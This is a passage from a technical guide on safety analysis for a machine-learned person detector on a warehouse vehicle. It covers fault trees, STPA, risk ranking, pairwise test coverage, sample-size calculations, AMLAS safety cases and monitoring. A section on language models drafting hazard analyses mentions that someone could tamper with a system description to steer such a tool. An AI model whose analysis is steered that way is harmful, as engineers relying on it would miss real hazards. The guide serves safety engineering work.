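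B + O + D·S

where B is brake failure, O is an override with a person in the way, D is a missed detection and S is a scanner failure. The analysts could not have learned this from the sensors' failure rates. They had to ask what the override does and why somebody would use it.

After the accident, retraining can make the detector less safe. Suppose the retraining team collects false alarms from the supervisor's log and labels every overridden stop as "no person". Pictures of people whom the supervisor overlooked then enter the training data as examples of empty lanes. The next detector stops less often for people kneeling among jackets, but its test score rises because the test labels come from the same log.

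Several constraints follow from this scenario:

- An override must leave the scanner's stop active unless somebody at the vehicle has checked the lane.
- The alarm message must show which sensor caused the stop and where the object is.
- The operator must limit the number of false alarms per shift as well as the rate per object.
- The retraining team must not treat an override as proof that nobody was there.

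Only the first would have prevented this collision regardless of what the supervisor believed. It also requires staff to walk to the vehicle whenever film blocks the scanner. If they have to do this too often, they will look for ways around the rule, so the limit on false alarms is also needed.

### No probabilities

An STPA of the warehouse does not estimate how often the override scenario will happen, so it cannot show that the protective stop meets SIL 2 or that one remedy reduces collisions more than another. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability is meaningful only for events that follow a stable random pattern, which software and people do not. They are partly right, because the chance of a wrong override changed when the jackets appeared, and a figure measured in autumn would have misled the operator in winter. But the frequencies of inputs to a learned detector can be measured,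 and a team with a limited budget has to decide what to fix first.

The simplest remedy is to use the two methods together, with STPA supplying events for the fault tree, as with the override. Analysts can also rank STPA's results directly, and Leveson and Thomas suggest doing so by the importance of the losses that each result traces back to. In the warehouse this separates late deliveries from injuries, but it leaves most of the results in one group, because nearly every scenario that involves a person can end in death.

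Berger describes a finer scheme, the Risk Priority Number (RPN), which uses scores from 1 to 5. For an unsafe control action,

RPN = severity × available time to respond × strength of knowledge

A high score means severe harm, little time to respond or weak knowledge. Analysts multiply the scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) for each unsafe control action, drop the actions with low RPNs and write loss scenarios only for the rest. They then rank the scenarios by multiplying each action's RPN by two more scores, one for the scenario's likelihood and one for how well they understand it.

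The products look more exact than they are. A severity of 5 is not five times as bad as a severity of 1, and multiplying can hide the worst outcomes. An action that could kill somebody, with scores of 5, 2 and 2, gets 20, while one that could cause a minor injury, with scores of 2, 4 and 3, gets 24 and ranks higher. Dropping actions early also means that nobody will look for the scenarios behind them. In September, analysts might have given "the supervisor overrides a stop" a low score. Berger advises involving system experts throughout, and reports from experience that the scheme shifts the workload towards estimating scores instead of reducing it.

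### Long lists

Berger warns that an STPA can produce hundreds or even thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. A team with no way to manage them may address trivial ones before important ones.

Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, met this problem when they analysed electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft in a project with the UK Civil Aviation Authority. They limited the last step to unsafe control actions in the two highest of five priority classes, but still obtained 432 requirements. Software that merged duplicates reduced these to 202, while keeping the link from each requirement to the causes and unsafe control actions behind it. Such duplication is to be expected when one remedy addresses several scenarios.

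To rank the requirements, experts scored each on four factors with fixed weights: the type of measure (0.4), whether regulations already cover it (0.3), and the time and cost of implementing it (0.15 each). Measures that design out a cause score highest, and training, signs and procedures score lowest. By that standard, keeping the scanner active during an override is better than telling the supervisor to look more carefully. The researchers then varied the scores by 10% in repeated simulations, calculated how much each requirement's rank changed, and combined the result with the priority of the unsafe control action behind it.

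The work contributed to a publication by the aviation authority, so regulators could evidently use the shorter list. The ranking is less reliable. Some requirements moved by more than five places between two simulations. Variations of 10% are small compared with a disagreement between experts about whether a measure needs minor or moderate effort, and the simulations did not vary the weights. Measures also rank higher for being cheap and quick, which is unrelated to how much harm they prevent. Chen and colleagues tested the framework on one case and do not claim it applies everywhere.

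The two ranking schemes also treat uncertainty in opposite ways. In the scheme Berger describes, weak knowledge raises a scenario's priority. Chen and colleagues add the variability of a requirement's rank to its average rank, so an unstable requirement moves down the list. That may suit a regulator who needs recommendations that will withstand objections. The warehouse team has more reason to move uncertain items up, because it does not yet know how often its supervisor overrides a stop while somebody is in the lane. It could begin to find out by spending a week checking the logs against the camera recordings.

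## What should be done when no engineering analysis exists?

Teams often add a learned component to a product that has no hazard list, SIL or fault tree. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) observes that practitioners seldom look for hazards before harm occurs. Traditional hazard analysis takes a lot of time, and the work often falls to software developers or model builders who may have no training in safety engineering.

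Suppose the warehouse operator bought its vehicle second-hand, without any documents, from a company that has since closed. The operator can see that the vehicle has a camera and a laser scanner, but does not know what the designers expected each one to do.

### AIST's procedure for an unanalysed system

AIST has a procedure for systems whose quality in use nobody has identified. A team can skip it if a conventional process, such as that of IEC 61508, has already established what the learned component must do. Otherwise it works through six steps:

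1. **Safety standard.** The team judges whether the system needs safety functions. If so, it selects IEC 61508 or the standard for its field.
2. **Purpose and setting.** It outlines what the system is for, where people will use it and which performance figures it must reach.
3. **Risk scenarios.** It looks for ways the system could fail to meet its requirements, its purpose or the demands of society, and lists the resulting harm.
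4. **Quality in use.** It decides which qualities the whole system must have in use, and how strictly.
5. **Division of functions.** It separates the functions of the learned component from those of the machinery and conventional software, and works out which parts each quality depends on.
6. **Level of the component.** It derives the level that the learned component must meet, which for safety is the AISL.

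For the fourth step, AIST's fallback is to take the highest level among the listed harms, separately for each external quality. AIST's third edition lists safety, AI performance and fairness, and the fourth adds privacy and security. For example, the vehicle's camera films workers all day, which belongs under privacy and would not appear in a list of injuries.

The fourth edition changes little else in these steps. AIST still lists the English translation as forthcoming, so a team that does not read Japanese can work from the third edition and add the two headings.

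### When to stop and commission a full process

The check for a safety standard comes first because it can show that the team needs specialists. AIST sets the threshold at a safety function of roughly SIL 1, or a foreseeable injury that is more than negligible. The English edition has "higher than SIL 1", but the Japanese wording includes SIL 1 itself. At or above this threshold, the team has to follow IEC 61508 or the standard for its field, which for driverless industrial trucks is ISO 3691-4. A team without functional safety engineers has to commission them.

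The threshold does not quite match the AISL table. For a serious injury that a supervisor can prevent, the table assigns AISL 1 and does not require IEC 61508, but the threshold does require the standard because a serious injury is not negligible. Following the threshold is safer, especially before anyone has shown that the supervisor can react in time. The light parcel cart is a borderline case because its AISL 1 roughly corresponds to SIL 1, but a bruised ankle may count as negligible.

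A team that passes this check should still stop later if it finds that an injury could be worse than it first assumed, or that people's safety depends on the learned component.

The second-hand vehicle can kill somebody when loaded, so the operator has to commission specialists. Until they finish, the operator should run the vehicle only where people cannot enter. The remaining steps are still worth doing, because the specialists will need to know the purpose, the setting and the likely hazards, and the warehouse staff know the building better than they do. However, the operator cannot use its own draft to declare the vehicle safe.

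### Four sources for a first list of risks

AIST recommends four starting points for listing risks, taken largely from Deckert's *NASA Hazard Analysis Process*. A later NASA presentation, *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024), describes hazard analysis as a "guided human enumeration", in which people go through a system asking what-if questions. In the warehouse, each starting point reveals different risks.

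**Standard lists.** Deckert's slides contain NASA's generic hazards list. Several entries lead to useful questions about the vehicle:

| Entry in NASA's list | What it could mean in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Collision or impacts | The vehicle hits a rack, which falls on somebody. |
| Loss of control | The vehicle rolls down the loading ramp when its battery is flat. |
| Electromagnetic interference | The radio link fails, and the supervisor's commands do not arrive. |
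| Utility outages | The lights go out, but the vehicle runs on its battery and drives on in the dark. |
| Common cause failures | One loose plug disconnects both the camera and the scanner. |

The power cut example shows how a general entry can help people with no knowledge of machine learning find a weakness in a learned detector, by prompting them to ask what happens when the lights go out.

The list has 26 entries according to AIST, but the slides have 25, probably because one long entry runs over two lines. The list comes from spaceflight, so some entries, such as flight termination systems, do not apply to a warehouse, and the team should record why it rejected them. More importantly, the list covers the machine better than the model, and no entry mentions training data or how people appear in camera images.

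ECSS (2008), a European space standard on hazard analysis, gives its own examples of generic hazards in an annex, so a team can compare the two lists.

**Earlier and similar systems.** The operator has no records for this vehicle, but it has an accident book for the forklift trucks that use the same aisles. If several entries concern one blind corner, that corner goes on the list.

AIST recommends brainstorming with the people who will use the system. A shift leader may know, for instance, that temporary staff sit on empty pallets during their breaks in December, which an engineer who visits in June would not see.

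A proof of concept is a preliminary project that tests whether an idea is feasible. AIST also counts operation in the real setting under special conditions, such as human monitoring, as a proof of concept. It treats what a team learns in an early stage of operation as proof-of-concept findings for the next stage. Developers may experiment freely during a proof of concept because they check the results again in the main development phase.

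The operator can run a trial without endangering anyone by parking the vehicle beside a busy aisle for ten working days with the camera running, and having somebody compare the detector's output with the recording. The trial might show that the detector loses a worker who is carrying a large carton, and mistakes a person's reflection in a wrapped pallet for a person. People in a meeting would be unlikely to predict these errors, because the errors depend on what this particular model has learned.

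AIST points out that before a model exists, analysts have to forecast its implementation, because some risks depend on the model's design and on how the software prepares its input. A poor forecast can distort the risk analysis. The operator already has the finished model and can observe it instead.

A trial can add risks to the list, but it is weak evidence for removing them. If a circumstance arises at random once in 20 working days on average, the chance that it never arises in ten working days is e^(−10/20), or 61%. The parked camera also covers only one aisle.

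For each hazard on the combined list, Deckert then asks the team to identify the effect and its severity, the causes and their likelihood, the controls, and a way to verify that the controls work. The team tracks the verification until it is complete.

### A workable order for the three methods

AIST does not prescribe an order for the three methods. If there are no documents, it makes sense to begin with a short STPA of the whole system, continue with a fault tree for the worst hazards, and then estimate the SIL or AISL. The team records its assumptions throughout.

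STPA comes first because it needs no failure rates. The team can draw the control structure after watching the vehicle and talking to the people who run it. This also reveals commands and bypasses that belong in the fault tree, such as the supervisor's override.

A fault tree takes more work and needs a well-defined top event, so the team draws one only for hazards that could kill or seriously injure somebody. The tree shows which devices people's safety depends on. The team estimates the SIL last because a SIL belongs to a safety function, and until then the team may not know which devices perform that function.

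AIST uses the AISL to decide how deep the analysis must go, which is an objection to leaving the AISL until last. The initial check for a safety standard largely meets this objection because it already requires a rough estimate of severity. If the final level is higher than expected, the team has to deepen the earlier analysis.

The team can keep the STPA short by including only injuries and the commands that move or stop the vehicle. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* similarly recommends that AI companies start with a narrow pilot and track its cost. They should judge the pilot by how many new loss scenarios it finds and how severe the losses are. Someone who works in system safety can learn the method within a few weeks, but a team of software developers should expect to need more time or help.

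### The vehicle without documents

As before, all the vehicle's numbers are illustrative.

The operator writes half a page on the vehicle's purpose and setting. The vehicle carries pallets of up to 800 kilograms between the loading dock and the racks. It runs for 4,000 hours a year on two shifts and must move 30 pallets an hour. Workers, visitors and forklift trucks normally use the same aisles.

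For a short STPA, the team chooses four commands: set the speed, stop, restart after a stop, and return the vehicle to service after maintenance. It checks each command against the four types of unsafe control action, so it has 16 questions to answer.

While drawing the control structure, the team finds a key switch that nobody can explain. They test the switch in a closed aisle with a cardboard figure. With the key turned, the scanner no longer stops the vehicle. The switch probably lets technicians drive the vehicle in a cramped workshop.

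The unsafe control action is returning the vehicle to service with the scanner still bypassed. A technician could easily do this because no lamp shows the key's position. The resulting constraint is that the vehicle must not drive automatically while the bypass is on.

The team also tests the supervisor's override and finds that it suspends the stops from both the detector and the scanner. The operator disables the override until the specialists have examined it.

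**Fault tree.** The top event is again "the vehicle strikes a person". The key adds a new basic event, K, which is that the scanner is bypassed. With the override still in the tree, the expression becomes

B + O + D·S + D·K

where B is brake failure, O is an override with a person in the way, D is a missed detection and S is any other scanner failure.

Suppose technicians use the key 24 times a year, forget to turn it back once in 20 times, and notice at the end of an eight-hour shift. The scanner is then out of action for

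24 × 1/20 × 8 = 9.6 hours a year

which is 0.24% of the vehicle's operating time. The earlier calculation assumed that the scanner fails in 0.1% of encounters. If encounters are spread evenly over the year, a forgotten key is more than twice as likely as all the other scanner failures together.

The team can reach this result without knowing the detector's miss rate, because D appears in both combinations. This holds only if the detector's misses are independent of both K and S. Even so, an interlock that prevents automatic driving while the key is turned is cheap, and the operator can install it without waiting for better data.

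**Estimate of the level.** The risk graph gave SIL 2 for the protective stop, but the team does not yet know whether the scanner can perform the stop alone. It measures how far the vehicle travels before it stands still:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t is the response time and a is the deceleration. The tests give t = 0.5 seconds and a = 1 metre per second squared. At the top speed of 2 metres per second, the vehicle needs 3 metres to stop. The scanner triggers the stop only 2 metres from an obstacle, so at this speed people depend on the detector to slow the vehicle earlier.

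The scanner can protect somebody standing in the lane only at speeds below about 1.56 metres per second. The operator sets the limit at 1.2 metres per second, and at that speed the vehicle stops in 1.32 metres. The remaining 0.68 metres allow for a slippery floor or a person who steps closer.

With this limit, the team provisionally assigns the detector AISL 0.2. Without it, the detector would be part of the protective stop and could need AISL 2. The specialists still have to confirm the SIL, the allocation and the speed limit before people return to the aisles.

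**Record of assumptions.** Deckert requires a rationale for the classification of each hazard. In a first analysis, much of this rationale consists of guesses and quick tests, so the team should write down what each result depends on:

| Assumption | Basis | Result that depends on it | When to check it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner triggers a stop 2 metres from an obstacle. | 20 tests with a cardboard figure | Speed limit | After any change to the scanner |
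| The vehicle slows by 1 metre per second squared. | Tests with a full load on a dry floor | Speed limit | Before driving on wet floors |
| Technicians forget the key once in 20 times. | One technician's estimate | Priority of the interlock | After three months of written records |
| The detector is not needed for the protective stop. | Calculation at 1.2 metres per second | AISL 0.2 | Before anyone raises the speed limit |

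A spreadsheet is enough for this. Teams that prefer a ready-made form can use AIST's assessment sheets or adapt the sample hazard register in the ECSS standard.

### Who does what

When a client commissions a learned component from a developer, AIST recommends that they agree on their roles for each step. Its example is a model made to order from scratch:

| Step | Client | Developer |
|---|---|---|
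| Safety standards | Checks whether existing standards apply | Confirms the result |
| Functional requirements | Describes them in ordinary language, including the qualities wanted in use | Reviews the description and clarifies the goals |
| Risk scenarios | Supplies a risk list from similar products, and any constraints | Analyses the risks with an established method and updates the list |
| Quality in use and external quality | Sets priorities and constraints | Proposes target levels |
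| System design | Reviews and confirms the design | Designs the system and provides material for the review |
| Level of the component | Reviews and confirms the level | Identifies and proposes the level |
| Internal quality | Reviews and confirms the proposal | Proposes target levels and methods |
| Quality work | Provides sources of data and reviews test reports | Carries out the work and reports on it |

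The check on whether a safety standard applies is a weak point in this division. The client may know little about functional safety and saves money if no standard applies. The developer only confirms the result and may not want to lose the contract. Both would be better protected if somebody independent of the project signed the decision.

If a client cannot state its priorities at the start, AIST lets the developer propose the quality in use during the first trial, and the two sides revise the roles as the client's ideas become clearer. Before the trial, they should agree on the conditions for ending it and on what it will deliver, such as a risk list and a test plan. If the trial continues into the main development without a clear end, nobody can predict how quality management will go, and AIST assigns that risk to the client.

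AIST also warns that a contract can leave parts of a task unassigned, for example by requiring the client to supply raw data without stating who cleans them and who checks the result. Developers must not train the model on test data that the client provided, because the model could then pass the test without being good enough for use. The contract should also cover quality management after release, including which data the system must collect in operation.

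The operator of the second-hand vehicle has no developer to share the work with, so it is responsible for the steps in both columns of the table. It can hire engineers for the technical steps, but only its own staff can describe how people behave in the aisles.

A team that uses an automated machine learning service is in a similar position. According to AIST, the provider of such a service is unlikely to do work for an individual project and usually does not explain why the service chose a particular algorithm. However, the team controls the training data and can analyse it.

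### Can a language model draft the first analysis?

A language model can write a long list of hazards in minutes, which is attractive to a team without one. Hong and colleagues propose that developers use a language model to partly automate STPA while people make the important decisions. They tried this with GPT-4o on an application that recommends hiking trails.

The model helped the researchers identify 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two US dollars. The model then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Without the model, the researchers would not have anticipated many of the hazards, such as recommending a trail in dangerous conditions.

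The researchers had planned a dashboard for monitoring the application. When they examined the control actions in the later steps, they saw that nothing ensured an operator would keep looking at it, especially after many false alerts. They added a process for removing false alerts and a monthly meeting with the operator. The warehouse supervisor poses the same kind of problem.

This is one worked example from a position paper. The paper does not compare the results with an expert analysis or count how many hazards were wrong or missing. Even the merged list is far longer than the ten or so hazards usual in STPA, and it includes the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing remedy rather than a hazard.

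Somebody also still has to judge hazards that take little effort to generate. At one minute each, 1,159 hazards would take more than 19 hours to read. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable as its scope grew. They warn that developers may rely too much on the model, and that people without safety training may produce a more superficial analysis.

*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2025) makes a more direct comparison. It compares ChatGPT's analyses of an automatic emergency brake for cars and a system that manages electricity demand with published STPA results from human experts. Two independent teams of experts checked the findings.

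The researchers tried three ways of working with ChatGPT. In the simplest, the experts gave it brief instructions once. In the other two, they consulted it repeatedly, with either one-way or two-way communication. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was not reliable enough to use without human experts, but that experts who interacted with it more might do better than experts alone.

Neither a more detailed description of the system nor general advice on writing prompts made a statistically significant difference to the results. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive. A team could therefore draw up a first list by asking an open question, then use the STPA prompts to sort the answers.

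Three features of the study limit what a team can conclude from it. The comparison stopped at unsafe control actions because the published baseline for the brake did not include loss scenarios. But in the warehouse, a loss scenario explained why a competent supervisor would override a correct stop. The baseline also listed inadequate sensor signals as a hazard, although in STPA they are a cause, so doing better than this baseline would not show that a model matches a good analysis. Finally, the study used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may perform differently.

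Qi and colleagues distinguish generally well-known risks from those that only people familiar with the application know. Analysts can use a language model to remind themselves of the first kind, and its output could well have included the risk that the vehicle might drive on in a power cut. The output could not have covered the key switch, because nobody had described it. This seriously limits the use of a language model for an undocumented system, because the team has yet to produce the description that the model takes as input.

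Later work has moved from single trials to tools and benchmarks. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, offer free software that uses language models for several STPA tasks. They report high accuracy on real STPA models built by engineers and researchers, but the operator has no such model to check the answers against. *SAFARI* (2026) is an industrial benchmark for hazard analysis and risk assessment with language models.

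The drafting tool can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards it identifies include model calls that the tool doesn't log, analyses that mix results from different model versions, and reports released with unresolved validation errors. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis.

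The warehouse team should therefore write its own list before it consults a language model, so that the model's suggestions do not narrow the search. The team can then ask the model for additions and check each one against the vehicle and the building. It should save the system description, prompts, answers and model version with the record of assumptions, and mark which entries came from the model. If the team later finds that its description omitted something like the key switch, it can identify the answers that relied on that description and ask again.

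## How do the findings become requirements on data, tests and monitoring?

A learned detector has training examples in place of a specification, so the team has to rewrite each hazard analysis finding as a description of the detector's input. The team then has to make sure the training and test data contain such inputs.

In the fault tree for the warehouse vehicle, a tall load in a dim aisle can hide a person from both sensors. For the camera, this corresponds to a picture in which the light is dim and a load partly hides the person. In AIST's terms, lighting is an attribute and "dim" is one of its values.

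Some findings become requirements on other parts of the system rather than on the data. The supervisor's override leads to a constraint on the vehicle's controls, which more pictures could not replace. Other findings depend on the order of events. The worker is visible in the first picture, then bends down and disappears from the detector's output, so the team needs video sequences rather than single pictures to test for this.

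### Which attributes to track

Warehouse pictures vary in countless ways, and the team can track only a few. AIST lists eight kinds of variation that developers might track. It expects them to track the first three in most cases and considers it reasonable to leave the last two to the model. The warehouse examples are not from AIST.

| Kind of difference | Warehouse example | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|
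| It changes the required output | A person or a hanging jacket | Track |
| The output is the same, but the specification names the difference | A person on foot or in a wheelchair | Track |
| It is likely to change performance sharply in operation | Bright or dim light | Track |
| The output is the same, but the model may find little in common between the cases | A person with free hands or behind a large carton | Decide case by case |
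| The team cannot easily collect it evenly | Winter and summer clothing | Decide case by case |
| People notice it easily, although none of the above applies | The colour of a helmet | Decide case by case |
| Nobody can describe it fully, but random samples capture it | The exact position of an arm | Leave to the model |
| Software can generate it | Small shifts and rotations of the picture | Leave to the model |

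The decision also depends on the risk. If the fault tree linked helmet colour to missed people, the team would track helmet colour, whatever its place in the table. The data still needs to vary in the attributes left to the model, and the team has to check that it does.

AIST recommends a feature tree as the final form for results from fault trees, STAMP and similar methods. Software engineers use such trees to describe the variants of a product. Here the root is "a person in the vehicle's lane", each branch is an attribute, and the leaves are its values. Suppose the warehouse team arrives at four branches:

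- Lighting: bright, dim or backlit
- Visibility: fully visible, partly hidden or mostly hidden
- Posture: standing, bending or crouching
- Clothing: reflective vest, ordinary clothes or dark coat

The team then marks the combinations that cannot occur, so that nobody later confuses them with rare ones that are missing from the data.

### Nine cases that cover every pair

Four attributes with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A team could list these, but ten such attributes would give 59,049. Software testers therefore cover every combination of a few attributes at a time. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the share of all t-value combinations that the tests contain. Pairwise coverage is the case t = 2.

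For the vehicle, nine cases are enough to include every pair of values:

| Case | Lighting | Visibility | Posture | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Fully visible | Standing | Reflective vest |
| 2 | Bright | Partly hidden | Crouching | Dark coat |
| 3 | Bright | Mostly hidden | Bending | Ordinary clothes |
| 4 | Dim | Fully visible | Crouching | Ordinary clothes |
| 5 | Dim | Partly hidden | Bending | Reflective vest |
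| 6 | Dim | Mostly hidden | Standing | Dark coat |
| 7 | Backlit | Fully visible | Bending | Dark coat |
| 8 | Backlit | Partly hidden | Standing | Ordinary clothes |
| 9 | Backlit | Mostly hidden | Crouching | Reflective vest |

The six pairs of attributes have nine pairs of values each, or 54 value pairs in all. Each case contains six of these, so nine cases cover all 54 with no repetition.

Some combinations in the table may be impossible. Suppose strong backlight occurs only at the loading dock, where no loads stand in the lane. Case 8 then cannot occur, but deleting it would also remove the pairs "backlit and standing" and "partly hidden and standing", which can occur, so the team needs two new cases to replace it. *ComOpT* (2021), an open-source tool for testing automated driving, handles such constraints with an optimisation program that proposes the feasible test adding the most coverage.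 Its developers used it on the Apollo driving software and found situations in which the car hit crossing pedestrians.

Pairwise coverage has a serious gap, because it can miss failures that occur only when three conditions coincide. Any three of the attributes have 27 combinations of values, and nine cases can contain only nine of them. Suppose the detector detects people who are crouching, in dim light or partly hidden, even when any two of these conditions hold, but fails when all three do. The table has "dim and crouching" in case 4, "dim and partly hidden" in case 5, and "partly hidden and crouching" in case 2, but no case has all three. The detector can therefore pass every case and still miss a worker crouching behind a load in a dim aisle.

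The fault tree and the STPA have already identified the dangerous combinations, so the team can add those by name, which takes fewer cases than the 27 that would cover every triple. One reading of AIST's requirement for its middle level of data design is that developers treat a combination of important risk factors as a unit and pair it with each value of the other attributes. For "dim and partly hidden", two new cases are enough, one with a crouching person in a dark coat and one with a standing person in ordinary clothes. Together with case 5, they combine the dangerous pair with every posture and every type of clothing. The team also adds a twelfth case from the STPA, a worker kneeling among hanging jackets, although the jackets are not in the feature tree.

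At the level that applies to AISL 1, AIST has the team choose how strict the coverage should be, pairwise or triple, and the choice can differ for each risk.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of software failures. Those studies concern real-world software in general, and they provide little evidence about testing pairs alone because the range includes four-way tests. The paper also warns that a fault may depend on more conditions than the tests combine, and suggests adding random tests. For automated driving, *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) found few studies that measured how many faults coverage-driven tests detect. The table of cases is best used to avoid forgetting something, not to measure safety.

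### How many examples each case needs

In conventional software, one test per case can be enough because the program follows the same path each time, but each case for the detector covers many different pictures. If the detector misses 20% of people in one case, a single test of that case will still pass four times out of five.

As with staged demands on a safety function, about 300 independent tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The exact number n follows from

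0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

which gives 299. With one miss, the same claim takes 473 tests. A claim of 5% takes only 59 tests without a miss. The detector in the fault tree misses 5% of people in the dim, partly hidden condition, so it would have about two chances in ten million of getting through 299 tests there.

The vehicle has 0.5 encounters an hour, and 2% of them are in this condition. (All the vehicle's numbers are again illustrative.) Waiting for 299 natural examples would take

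299 / (0.5 × 0.02) = 29,900 hours

or about 3.4 years of continuous running. A team that stages ten encounters an hour in a closed aisle needs about 30 hours.

Running 299 tests on each of the 81 combinations would take 24,219 tests. The 12 selected cases would take 3,588, and the team can reduce this further by running the full 299 only on combinations that could lead to a collision.

The detector's target has to come from the system analysis. Suppose the operator wants fewer than one collision in a million hours. If a load blocks the scanner in 10% of the detector's misses in the dim, partly hidden condition, the detector could miss only about 0.05% of people there, and showing this would take about 5,900 tests without a miss. If a second scanner at another height removed the blocking, the present detector would already meet the operator's target with its 5% miss rate. It therefore makes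 sense to price a second scanner before collecting 5,900 examples.

If an event occurs once in a million inputs and training requires 100 examples of it, a training dataset in natural proportions would need 100 million inputs. AIST therefore accepts that a safety team may include rare, dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, even if the model then handles ordinary cases somewhat less well. Japan AISI also notes that representative data can differ from balanced data, because real-world cases are not evenly distributed.

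The tests can overrepresent rare cases as long as the team reports the miss rate for each condition. With 1,000 tests in ordinary conditions and 1,000 in the dim, partly hidden condition, the raw average miss rate would be about 2.55%. Weighting the two miss rates by the conditions' real shares of 98% and 2% gives the 0.198% used in the fault tree.

### Do the test cases represent real ones?

The 299 tests have to be independent and resemble real encounters, and staging them does not guarantee either. If ten volunteers each crouch behind the same pallet 30 times, they produce 300 tests, but the detector may find all ten volunteers for the same reason, such as the colour of the pallet.

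A simple calculation shows how much a missing kind of case matters. Suppose the staged tests resemble 90% of the real encounters in the condition, and the detector misses 1% of people in these. In the other 10%, the loads wear shiny film that nobody included, and it misses 30%. The real miss rate is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 3.9%

and no number of further tests with the same pallets would reveal it.

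AIST has teams check the data for each case for bias in attributes that the case does not fix. For example, if every picture of a dim aisle comes from the same aisle, a model may learn that aisle's floor markings. When a team cannot get enough data for a case, AIST lets the team loosen the coverage standard, provided it records the gap and checks the case in tests of the whole system.

Synthetic pictures can also cover rare cases. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) describes a method that turns each combination of attribute values into a written prompt, from which a text-to-image model generates pictures. A combinatorial test plan limits the number of combinations, and the method then identifies those on which the classifier does badly. For the warehouse, this is a way to search for weaknesses with little effort. It gives weaker evidence for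 a miss rate, because generated pictures may lack the noise and distortion of the vehicle's camera. A team can check this by staging some of the generated scenes and comparing the results.

Even when the images are realistic, a system that succeeds on the sampled cases may still fail on very similar ones. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) calls this problem brittleness.

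### Linking hazards to evidence with AMLAS

By now the team has a chain that runs from a collision to a set of pictures, and somebody outside the team will want to check it. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, guides developers in building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set it out in six stages. For the warehouse, they could look like this:

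| Stage | Task | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Allocate system safety requirements to the component | The detector must report anyone in the lane before the vehicle is within 5 metres. |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into terms that suit a model | It must miss fewer than 1% of people in each named combination. |
| 3. Data | Define, collect and check the data | Pictures must come from the vehicle's type of camera and include every named combination. |
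| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and record the reasons for each choice | The team selects the candidate with the fewest misses in the named combinations. |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers have not used | A separate group stages 299 encounters for each named combination. |
| 6. Deployment | Test the model in the system and plan its monitoring | The group repeats tests on the vehicle's own computer and logs the assumptions. |

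The stage 1 requirement contains no model or metric terms, so safety engineers can check it without knowing machine learning. Hawkins and colleagues allow a lighter requirement if a conventional component provides redundancy. They also want the allocation to reflect the role of human overseers, including their tendency to trust a machine too much. In the warehouse, the scanner justifies a lighter requirement only where it can sense the person.

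The translation in stage 2 can lose part of the original requirement. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) follows a stop-sign detector through all six stages. One system-level requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two others limit false detections and position errors. The model requirement merges all three into a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors. A model could reach that score with few false detections and too many misses. Paterson and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that a model meeting the threshold also satisfies each original requirement. The warehouse team avoids the problem by stating its requirement as a miss rate from the start.

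The example from Paterson and colleagues also shows why a team needs to plan which combinations of features its data will cover. It has six features, such as rain, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four values, and the data must include every viable combination. That gives 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations before impossible ones are removed. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that complete coverage is hard to achieve in open settings. A team that instead uses pairwise coverage plus specific named combinations should justify this in the safety case.

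AMLAS starts from the results of the hazard analysis, on the explicit assumption that they are correct. If the STPA overlooked the supervisor's override, all six AMLAS stages could succeed and the safety case would still omit it.

### Turning assumptions into monitoring

The deployment stage produces a log of assumptions. An entry in the log protects nobody unless somebody finds out when it stops being true, so the warehouse team gives each one a measurement, a threshold and a response:

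| Assumption | Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of encounters are dim with a load partly hiding the person. | A sample of 500 recorded meetings with people | 18 or more in this condition | Keep the vehicle out of the affected aisles and recalculate the fault tree. |
| The detector misses 5% of people in this condition. | 60 staged encounters a month | 7 or more misses | Return to the previous model or restrict the route. |
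| A load blocks the scanner in 10% of these misses. | Scanner readings for the last 10 staged misses | 4 or more blocked | Lower the loads or add a scanner. |
| The scanner otherwise fails in 1 encounter in 1,000. | A test stop before each shift | 1 failure | Take the vehicle out of service. |
| The camera still sees as it did in the tests. | A picture of a fixed marker at the charging station | The marker is blurred or out of place | Clean or realign the camera before the next trip. |

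Each threshold is a compromise between false alarms and late ones. If the share of meetings with the rare condition is still 2%, a sample of 500 meetings contains 18 or more with the rare condition less than 2% of the time. If the share has risen to 6%, it does so about 99% of the time. Collecting 500 encounters would take 1,000 hours, but the vehicle meets about ten people an hour, so collecting 500 meetings takes only 50. Using meetings instead requires one more assumption, that the condition is as common among all meetings as among encounters.

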